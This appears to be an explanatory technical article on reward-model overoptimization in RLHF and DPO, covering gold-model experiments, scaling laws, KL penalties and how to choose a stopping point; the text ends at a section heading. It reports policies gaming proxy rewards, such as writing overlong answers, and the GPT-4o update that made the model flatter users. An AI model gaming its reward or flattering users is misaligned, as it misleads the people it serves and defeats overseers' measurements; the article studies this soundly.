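# Preference Training Without a Known Stopping Point: Which Methods Tolerate Over-Training, and How to Decide When to Stop

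## What over-training means in preference optimization

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training. The model first learns to predict text, then learns to answer instructions by imitating good answers (supervised fine-tuning). In the preference stage, people, or other models standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Developers use this stage for qualities such as helpfulness, which are hard to define with a rule but fairly easy for people to recognize when comparing two answers.

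More of this training helps only up to a point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to optimize a learned score of summary quality to varying degrees, then asked human labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, and under the heaviest optimization the learned score was anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. Whoever runs such training has to decide when to stop, usually without seeing the quality they care about. How much quality is lost by stopping too early or too late therefore matters as much as where the peak lies.

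### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The raw material is a set of preference pairs: a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that a labeler preferred, and the response $y_l$ that lost. To turn choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and makes the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

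$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have the same hidden score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. In this model, the hidden score is the true reward, the quality people care about.

Nobody can observe the hidden score, so developers fit a reward model to the pairs. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the proxy reward. Training raises the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the labelers' choices.

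In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward the high scorers. The standard term for the model in this role is the policy, $\pi$: a distribution over responses to a prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the recipe to pretrained language models, with a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The objective is

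$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r$ is the proxy reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the supervised model from which preference training starts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the natural log of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, measured in nats. At 5 nats, a typical response is about 150 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model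 was trained on.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same objective in one step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. The rescaling factor is a sum over all possible responses, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But the formula also runs backward. It expresses the reward as β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two responses to one prompt, that term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

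$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training with this loss requires only passes over the stored pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling. The log-ratio times β acts as an implicit proxy reward. Other direct preference losses keep the expression inside the brackets and change the function around it. For example, IPO replaces the logistic function with a squared error.

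Best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to use a reward model, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy.

### Overoptimization and overfitting

A model overfits when it memorizes peculiarities of its training examples. Its loss on those examples keeps falling while its loss on held-out examples of the same kind starts to rise. The usual remedy is to monitor the held-out loss and stop training when it starts rising. A reward model can overfit its preference pairs in this way.

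Overoptimization is the regime in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. The held-out loss may give no warning of it, because held-out pairs from the original dataset test the reward model only on the distribution of responses that labelers compared, and training moves the policy to a different distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a second layer of generalization, in which the preference model must extend from the comparisons in the dataset to whatever the optimized policy produces. Stronger optimization moves those responses further from the dataset.

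Suppose, for example, that the longer answer is always the better one in the labeled data. A reward model will learn that longer is better, and its predictions will be correct on held-out pairs. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data. The extra length no longer improves them, but the reward model keeps scoring them higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this example and also reports real policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

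The same gap appears in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Take one prompt, three possible responses, and two comparisons in which one labeler preferred the first response to the second and another preferred the second to the first. Any policy that gives those two responses equal probability minimizes the DPO loss. That includes a policy that splits all the probability evenly between them and one that puts all of it on the third response, which no labeler saw. A held-out comparison of the first two responses would not distinguish these policies either, because both have the same loss on it.

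Their experiments with real models support the same conclusion. Quality often began to fall before training had finished a single pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same pairs cannot explain the decline. For DPO, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was closely related to how often a judge preferred the model's summaries. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) call early stopping on validation loss unreliable because the loss is only a loose proxy for the quality of what the model generates.

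Researchers disagree somewhat about what sort of problem this is. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* treats it as a problem of measurement rather than generalization, because the policy does improve on the proxy, even on validation data, but the proxy is the wrong target. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, emphasize coverage, meaning how well the preference data represent the responses a given policy would produce. The policy cannot evaluate alternatives that the data leave out. If coverage is the problem, fresh labels on the policy's current responses should help, as they did in several studies that Huang and colleagues cite. But if labelers reward the wrong thing even in responses they have seen, more labels from the same source will reproduce the error. Both problems occur, sometimes in the same training run.

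### Why the peak stays hidden

The direct way to find the peak is to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model) periodically, have each one write fresh responses, and ask people to judge them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) called this the rigorous way to study the question and did it for some runs, but found it slow and expensive. Existing labels can't be reused because each checkpoint writes responses that nobody has judged.

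Telling a 52% win rate from a coin flip, at two standard errors, takes about 2,500 comparisons. Differences this small matter because quality changes slowly near a smooth peak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), a study of creative writing, usually evaluated its policies at 47 points along a run of about 460 steps. Collecting 2,500 human comparisons at each point would take nearly 120,000 for one run. The entire summarization dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released holds about 65,000, and their training set took thousands of labeler hours. Using fewer points and accepting wider error bars would reduce the work but locate the peak less precisely.

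The judgments are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four samples, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random guessing would give 25%. They also warned against evaluating a model with the same group of people whose labels trained it, because high ratings would then show that the model fits those raters' preferences and quirks, which may differ from what the developers wanted.

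A cheaper check uses a second reward model instead of people. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimized the policy against one and graded it with the other. The two scores agreed early in training and later diverged. The researchers acknowledged that the two models may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the policy is improving.

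The usual substitutes for the true reward can all look good while a model gets worse, even at a company with many users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and began to roll it back three days later. Nobody has shown that an earlier checkpoint of that run would have been better, so this is not a measured case of training past a peak.

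### Making the peak visible with a gold reward model

Most of what researchers know about the peak comes from a simulation in which a large reward model stands in for human labelers. Ziegler and colleagues used an early version, with a sentiment classifier as the mock labeler. Gao and colleagues turned this idea into the standard design. They treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called this model the gold reward model. It marked the higher-scoring response in each pair of responses to the same prompt as preferred, which produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of them held back for validation. They trained much smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy alone and scored the results with both models. The gold score did not influence the optimization, and they could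 measure it as often as they liked because a model computed it. The proxy score keeps climbing while the gold score rises, peaks and falls.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the size gap is meant to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses the same design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, and gives the same justification.

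Still, the gold model is itself a model, which limits what the experiments can establish. The main omission, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that real labels can differ from what people want, whereas the simulation defines the labels as the truth. They also note that reward models may be substantially correlated. If the gold and proxy models shared a weakness, the gold score would not fall when the policy exploited it, and the simulated peak would come later than the real one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses the synthetic setup because a human study was unaffordable, points out that models judge more consistently than people do, so simulated labels are less noisy.

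The gold model can also become less reliable as the policy changes and its outputs move away from the text the gold model was trained on. The creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues uses a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on votes on Reddit stories. It agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but the researchers caution that this does not establish its reliability on what a policy writes later in training. Other experiments use a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 as the judge, which raises the same concern. These limits make gold-model results better evidence about how methods compare under one judge than about how many steps a run with human labels can tolerate.

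### What it means to fail gracefully

If we don't know when performance will peak during training, most runs will stop somewhat before or after the peak. We can learn little about how a method behaves in those runs from its best score, and more from three measurable properties.

One is retained gain, the share of the peak's improvement that survives an overshoot:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{ref}}}{R_{\text{peak}} - R_{\text{ref}}}$$

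Each $R$ is the true reward, or a gold score used in its place, measured after the overshoot, at the reference model or at the peak. A value of 1 means that the overshoot lost none of the gain from training, and 0 means that the reward has fallen back to the reference model's level. The value means little without the size of the overshoot, for example twice as many steps as it took to reach the peak.

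Another is the width of the range of nearly optimal settings, for example those that achieve at least 90% of the peak gain. The setting may be the number of steps, β, the learning rate or the n in best-of-n. If the range is wide, an imprecise guess can still get most of the gain. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) gives an example of a sweep without a wide range. It tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and step count for DPO on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One combination improved results in the airline, retail and banking domains, another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third badly damaged performance in airline and retail.

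The last is whether training can leave the model worse than the reference model it started from. Barla and colleagues list this among the known risks of DPO, and some methods have theoretical guarantees against ending much below the reference. It can happen without any overshoot, as an example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single adjustable parameter that makes the second response less likely whenever it makes the first more likely. The untrained policy chooses evenly among the three, for an average reward of 1. If comparisons between the first and third responses dominate the data, DPO makes the first more likely and the second, which is the best, the least likely. The average reward falls below 1 from the first step onward. With equal numbers of each comparison, DPO raises the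 average instead.

The invented figures below show how much two methods with the same peak can differ. The true reward here is the win rate against the reference model, so 50% means no change.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate at step 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Step 500 | 64% | 61% |
| Step 750 | 69% | 66% |
| Step 1,000 (peak) | 70% | 70% |
| Step 1,500 | 69% | 62% |
| Step 2,000 | 67% | 56% |
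| Step 4,000 | 63% | 43% |
| Retained gain at twice the peak's steps | 85% | 30% |
| Tested steps with at least 90% of the peak gain | 750 to 1,500 | 1,000 only |
| Falls below the reference model by step 4,000 | no | yes |

These methods have the same best score. But someone who stopped at random at one of the five checkpoints from step 500 to step 2,000 would average 67.8% with method A and 63% with method B. Even if method B peaked several points higher, it could still be the worse choice for anyone who cannot locate its peak.

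The ranking of real runs can reverse this way too. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with online DPO, in which a judge model labels fresh pairs from the current policy throughout training. With a judge they had trained for the task, which reasoned before each verdict, the policy peaked at 803 on the gold model's Elo scale (a rating computed from pairwise wins, as in chess) but fell to 501 by step 460. With the untrained version of the same judge, the policy had a lower peak but scored 542 at that step.

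## How much optimization a reward model can bear

Gao and colleagues showed that the gold score rises, peaks and falls, and they fitted a formula to the curve. In their main experiment, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and they varied the size of the proxy reward model. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and set the penalty for drifting from the reference model to zero.

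### The reinforcement-learning curve

Their curve measures progress by distance from the reference model instead of by training steps. KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so they took its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. A policy at 25 nats is at distance 5, and one at 100 nats is at distance 10. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

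Here $R$ is the gain over the reference model, in standard deviations of the gold score, and the logarithm is natural. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to measured gold scores, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient of the same name. At small distances the α term dominates and the reward climbs. As $\log d$ grows, the β term slows the climb and eventually reverses it. (Best-of-n sampling follows a different curve.)

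The peak is where the slope, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, equals zero:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

The peak's distance depends exponentially on the ratio α/β, so small errors in the ratio move the peak a long way. A ratio of 3 would put the peak at a distance of 7.4, or about 55 nats, while a ratio of 3.3 would put it at about 99 nats. A 10% error in the ratio nearly doubles the estimated KL at which training should stop. Fitting α and β also requires gold scores from points along the run, which a real run doesn't have.

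Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore lets improvement continue for longer, but does not make early training much more productive. If α/β starts at 3, cutting β by 10% moves the peak 40% further out and makes it 26% higher.

They think the gold reward eventually falls mainly because the policy moves away from the responses the reward model learned from. If the proxy reward were just the gold reward plus independent noise, optimization would select partly for noise, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. For example, if the gold reward and the noise were normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of gold reward. The policy's move away from familiar responses would also explain why β shrinks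 as reward models get larger, if larger models are more reliable on unfamiliar text. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

### What a wrong stopping point costs

The formula cannot locate the peak of a new run, but it does imply how much a miss costs. Suppose training stops at $k$ times the peak distance. Substituting $d = k\,d^*$ makes α and β cancel, which leaves the retained gain as a function of $k$ alone:

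$$\frac{R(k\,d^*)}{R(d^*)} = k\,(1 - \ln k)$$

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 2.72 (*e*) | 7.39 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the multiples of distance can also serve as multiples of training time. Gao and colleagues found that KL then grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so distance grew roughly in proportion to steps. If the peak comes at 1,000 steps, a run of 2,000 keeps 61% of the peak gain, and a run of about 2,700 keeps none. Any stopping point from about 590 to 1,480 steps keeps at least 90%. In their experiments, adding a penalty acted much like early stopping. With a penalty, distance can level off, so the conversion to steps no longer works.

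Stopping at half the optimal distance loses 15% of the peak gain, while stopping at twice that distance loses 39%. Overshooting is worse when errors are measured as ratios, but not when they are measured in steps. If the peak is at 1,000 steps, stopping 500 steps early loses 15%, while stopping 500 steps late loses only 11%. But someone who has never seen the peak is more likely to be wrong by some factor than by a known number of steps, so it is better to stop somewhat before the best guess. For example, if the guess is 1,000 steps and the true peak is equally likely to be at 500 or 2,000, stopping at 1,000 keeps 73% of the peak gain on average, while stopping at about 660 keeps 82%.

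These figures depend on the fitted curve, which is least reliable near the start of training because its slope at distance zero is infinite, which cannot be right. The top row of the table therefore probably makes very early stopping look better than it is. Gao and colleagues tried a version with a finite slope, using $\log(1+d)$ in place of $\log d$, but it extrapolated substantially worse to larger distances. They also used mostly default PPO settings and warn that other settings might produce different trends.

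### Later runs against the curve

Recent experiments reproduce the rise and fall with newer models and different kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters against rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged which criteria a response met, and its verdicts were the proxy reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark.

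When the 8-billion-parameter policy was trained on medical questions, its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. Its score from the training judge kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Both runs used the same policy, training judge and recipe, so tolerance for extra steps in one domain may not carry over to another.

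Some features of the reward barely affect the peak but also change how much is lost after it. Yang and colleagues repeated the science run with a random half of each rubric's criteria left out at every step, so that no criterion earned reward every time. The peak was 69.8%, only slightly higher than before, but the score fell 16.4 points by step 600 instead of 21.5. They ran nearly every configuration only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain, although the pattern recurred across most model sizes and both domains.

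The creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. The run whose rating fell from 803 to 501 peaked at step 320 and reached the lower figure at step 460, after about 1.44 times as many steps. If the policy's distance grew in proportion to its step count, the formula predicts a loss of about 8% of the gain. A 302-point Elo loss would then imply a total gain of around 3,600 points, but the best policy in the study's widest comparison reached a rating of only 1,736. Either distance grew faster than step count, which is possible because the run used online DPO instead of PPO, or the decline was steeper than the formula predicts.

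A reward model can also look accurate and still support almost no optimization. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred response in 83% of test pairs. GPT-4o then compared a PPO policy trained on it with the starting model. The policy won 50.8% of the comparisons at step 79 and 46.8% at step 158. Both figures are close to 50%, and the policy may have peaked before step 79, but these results show no sign that it kept 61% of its peak gain, as the formula predicts after a doubling. These runs suggest that the right half of the table is closer to an optimistic case than a typical one.

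### Reward-model size, data and policy size

In the creative-writing experiments, larger judges kept improving the policy even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Raychev and colleagues held the policy at 4 billion parameters and varied the size of the judge. With judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, the policy's peak rating was 1,488 with a judge of 4 billion parameters, 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. With judges that reasoned first, the gains were less regular, and the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one. Most of these peaks came within the last 40 steps of a window of about 460, so the results are better evidence of how high a better judge can raise a policy's rating than of how long the policy can safely train.

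Gains were smaller when the test was accuracy on benchmarks. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies and reward models with roughly 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, code and general chat. In one comparison, PPO with a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised the average over five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3. Larger reward models added modest gains. Most of the improvement came early in training, after which the proxy reward kept rising but benchmark scores barely changed. For someone unsure when to stop, a plateau is a much milder problem than a decline. The plateau may be partly due to the reward model, which was trained on answers marked correct or incorrect as well as on preferences.

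More preference data also helps, once there is enough of it. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Larger reward models did not cross this threshold much sooner, although the researchers note that other, internal results contradicted this finding. Extra passes over the same data made little difference. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Past the threshold, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not vary as cleanly with the amount of data as with reward-model size.

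The number of comparisons also doesn't fully describe what a dataset contains. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites an estimate from Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study that each doubling of the data raised reward-model accuracy by 1.1%. Other researchers saw accuracy still improving at 2.9 million examples. The 2024 paper's own tests on four datasets suggest that for some tasks 10,000 examples, or a tenth of the dataset, are enough, and that composition may matter more than size. Hou and colleagues found that adding new prompts improved a reward model more than adding new responses to the same prompts.

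Accuracy on held-out pairs is weak grounds for deciding how far to train. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their combination of size and data, and found weak evidence for it. In the creative-writing study, however, judges that reasoned first were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, yet judges that answered directly produced policies with higher peaks in seven of eight matched settings. One judge improved from 79.2% to 82.3% accuracy in its last 50 steps of training but became a worse source of reward. The gold model in this study also answered directly, which may have favored judges that did the same. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

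Evidence on the size of the policy is mixed. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, and Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies benefit less from a fixed reward model. Surprisingly, the two policies in Gao and colleagues' comparison peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy had a lower KL after the same number of steps, so if anything it could train for longer.

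Raychev and colleagues saw the opposite with one type of judge. Against a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, larger policies peaked earlier: the two smallest near the end of the run, the 4-billion policy around step 320, and the 8-billion policy around step 130. Against a directly answering judge of the same size, the 8-billion policy was still improving at step 450. These peaks are measured in steps, and the researchers do not consider their KL records good enough to show whether the policies peaked at the same KL distance. Until someone measures this properly, it is unsafe to apply a step count found with a small policy to a larger one.

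### A budget set by the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues left open how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a theoretical answer. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, the policy has stayed too close to the reference model to make full use of the data. If $K$ is larger, the data limit the true reward, and moving further from the reference model cannot increase it. A sensible budget for that movement therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

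The paper's model is a selection problem over a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$, and the policy must choose among the relevant ones. Before the policy has any preference data, it chooses blindly, so its expected reward is the average. The data then shows which response is better in each of $M$ pairs, which were picked without knowledge of the rewards.

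One half of the upper bound comes from the KL budget. To beat the average, the policy has to shift probability toward responses that happen to be good, and every shift uses up some KL. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to at most

$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for any positive number $t$. The tightest limit comes from choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, and it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A budget of 2 nats thus allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and 8 nats at most four. Quadrupling the KL only doubles the possible gain, which matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured.

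The other half comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest, so choosing one of those gives the average reward in expectation. On average, about $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than take the best one. The best of many draws from a normal distribution rises very slowly with the number of draws: it averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws and 3.9 for 10,000. In general the excess is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ for $N$ draws. With a small correction for the case where every option is below average, the two halves combine into

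$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound also holds when labelers make random errors, since noise can't add information.

Aouad and colleagues then show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compare every pair, and pick from the resulting ranking. When both the budget and the data are large, the gain approaches the same formula with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of the data term. The square root halves the logarithm's growth, so the budget this policy can use grows only half as fast with $M$ as the limit allows.

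The theory leaves out the fall after the peak, which matters most to someone worried about over-training. In the construction, the proxy for each response is its expected true reward given all the comparisons. A policy optimizing this proxy gets, on average, exactly the reward that the proxy predicts, so a looser budget never hurts it, and the gain just stops growing. The decline in real runs comes from reward models that give confident but wrong scores to responses they have little data on, and the size of those errors depends on more than the size of the dataset.

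A related theory, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), does predict a fall in true reward. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable optimizer of almost any fixed proxy ends up worse than a policy chosen with no information about the true reward, unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of that information. The amount cannot exceed the number of bits used to communicate the proxy. Limiting the optimizer's capability by the right amount prevents the fall and produces valuable outcomes. The theory concerns highly capable agents acting on the world, and it gives no figure in nats for how much optimization a language model can tolerate.

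### Testing the data rule

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters to test how peak gain depends on the amount of preference data. The gold model labeled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a fixed language model and applied the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n, they tried values of n up to 8,192. In reweighting, they weighted each response exponentially by its proxy reward, which approximates the exact solution of the RLHF objective without training the language model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across all the settings they tried.

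They fitted a line to these peak gains as a function of $\sqrt{\log M}$. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explained. They made the noisy labels by drawing each preference at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed about a third of the labels.

| Proxy size (parameters) | Labels | Best-of-n | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
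| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

These fits clearly rule out faster growth. With the smallest proxy and exact labels, a line in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80% of the variation and a line in $M$ only 57%. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is much weaker, because the two have nearly the same shape over this range. The plain logarithm explained 99.0% of the variation there, and with noisy labels and the smallest proxy it fitted slightly better than the square root. It is safe to conclude that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but the exact form remains open.

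The experiment measured the height of the peak but did not check whether the KL at the peak grows with $\log M$, which is the part of the theory that would set a stopping point. The range of n may also have been too small to test this. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to 8 nats, whereas $\log M$ reaches 12.6 at 300,000 comparisons. If $p$ is close to 1, the rule's budget passes 8 nats at only about 3,000 comparisons, and for larger datasets the limit on n could have constrained the policy before the data did. If $p$ is much smaller, the range was sufficient. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, because it represents how far preferences about one prompt carry over to another.

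A team can still use the rule to adjust its optimization budget when the dataset grows. Ten times as many comparisons raise $\log M$ by $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, whatever the starting size. Under the more cautious version, the usable budget grows half as fast, by about 1.15 nats. Suppose the team has used 30,000 comparisons and found, by checking with trusted labels, that quality peaks at 8 nats under best-of-n. With 300,000 comparisons, it might look for the new peak between about 9 and 10 nats. The largest possible gain would rise by at most 13%, a modest improvement for ten times the data.

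The logarithmic rule does not give an absolute budget by itself. The team in this example had to find its first peak by measuring quality, and the experimenters found every peak by looking at the gold reward. A budget found with best-of-n also cannot be used for a PPO run, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL to achieve the same improvement. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy in their experiments, so applying their rule to a training run is an extrapolation. They name policy training and human labels as the next things to test.

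## Penalties, caps and schedules on distance from the starting model

Gao and colleagues fit their curve to runs with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the policy kept moving away for as long as training continued. Developers usually add some restraint. They can penalize distance, aim for a chosen distance, cap the distance, change the penalty over time, or update the reference model. These methods change where the policy ends up if nobody stops the run, but they don't make the reward model more accurate.

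### A fixed coefficient

The simplest restraint is a penalty with a constant coefficient β in the RLHF objective. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty kept the policy where the reward model was valid. It was also part of the task, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

When β is zero, the objective is just the expected reward and, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, does not depend on the starting model. An unattended run moves toward whichever response has the highest proxy reward, however unlikely the reference model was to write it. When β is positive, the run moves instead toward the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, the exact solution from which DPO is also derived. At that point the reward and the penalty balance, and further training has no net effect.

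A simple case shows how far away this point is. Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Multiplying by $e^{r/\beta}$ moves the whole bell curve up by $s^2/\beta$ without changing its width, and the policy settles at

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}$$

With $s = 1$, a β of 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 12.5 nats, and a β of 0.1 gives 50 nats. Halving β quadruples the KL divergence, and so does doubling the scale of the rewards. A β copied from another project is therefore of little use unless the rewards have the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses.

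### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested several penalty coefficients with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL from the reference model, the gold score, which represents true reward, was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty made the policy stop moving away from the reference model sooner, so the gold score leveled off earlier. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL. This widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, so they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

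They had some evidence that this result was particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, so it may not hold for other training setups. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself. This slows the drift from the reference model too, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, though the researchers did not know why.

If the equivalence holds, someone who knew where the peak was could stop there and would not need a penalty. A penalty still helps someone who doesn't know, because it makes the run settle at some distance from the starting model instead of drifting further away. A penalized run that has settled at the peak distance can continue for many times the steps it took to get there and stay at roughly the same distance.

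But β must be chosen too, and the penalty doesn't make that guess easier. Suppose the right value is 0.1. In the normal case above, a run with β at 0.05 settles at twice the peak distance, and one with β at 0.2 settles at half of it. The fitted formula gives the same losses for these runs as for misjudging the number of steps by a factor of two.

A settled run gives people time to judge it. A developer can start with a large β, wait until KL stops growing, check quality with a few trusted labels, then lower β and repeat. It makes sense to approach the peak from the large-β side because overshooting it by some factor does more harm than undershooting it by the same factor.

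### Steering toward a target distance

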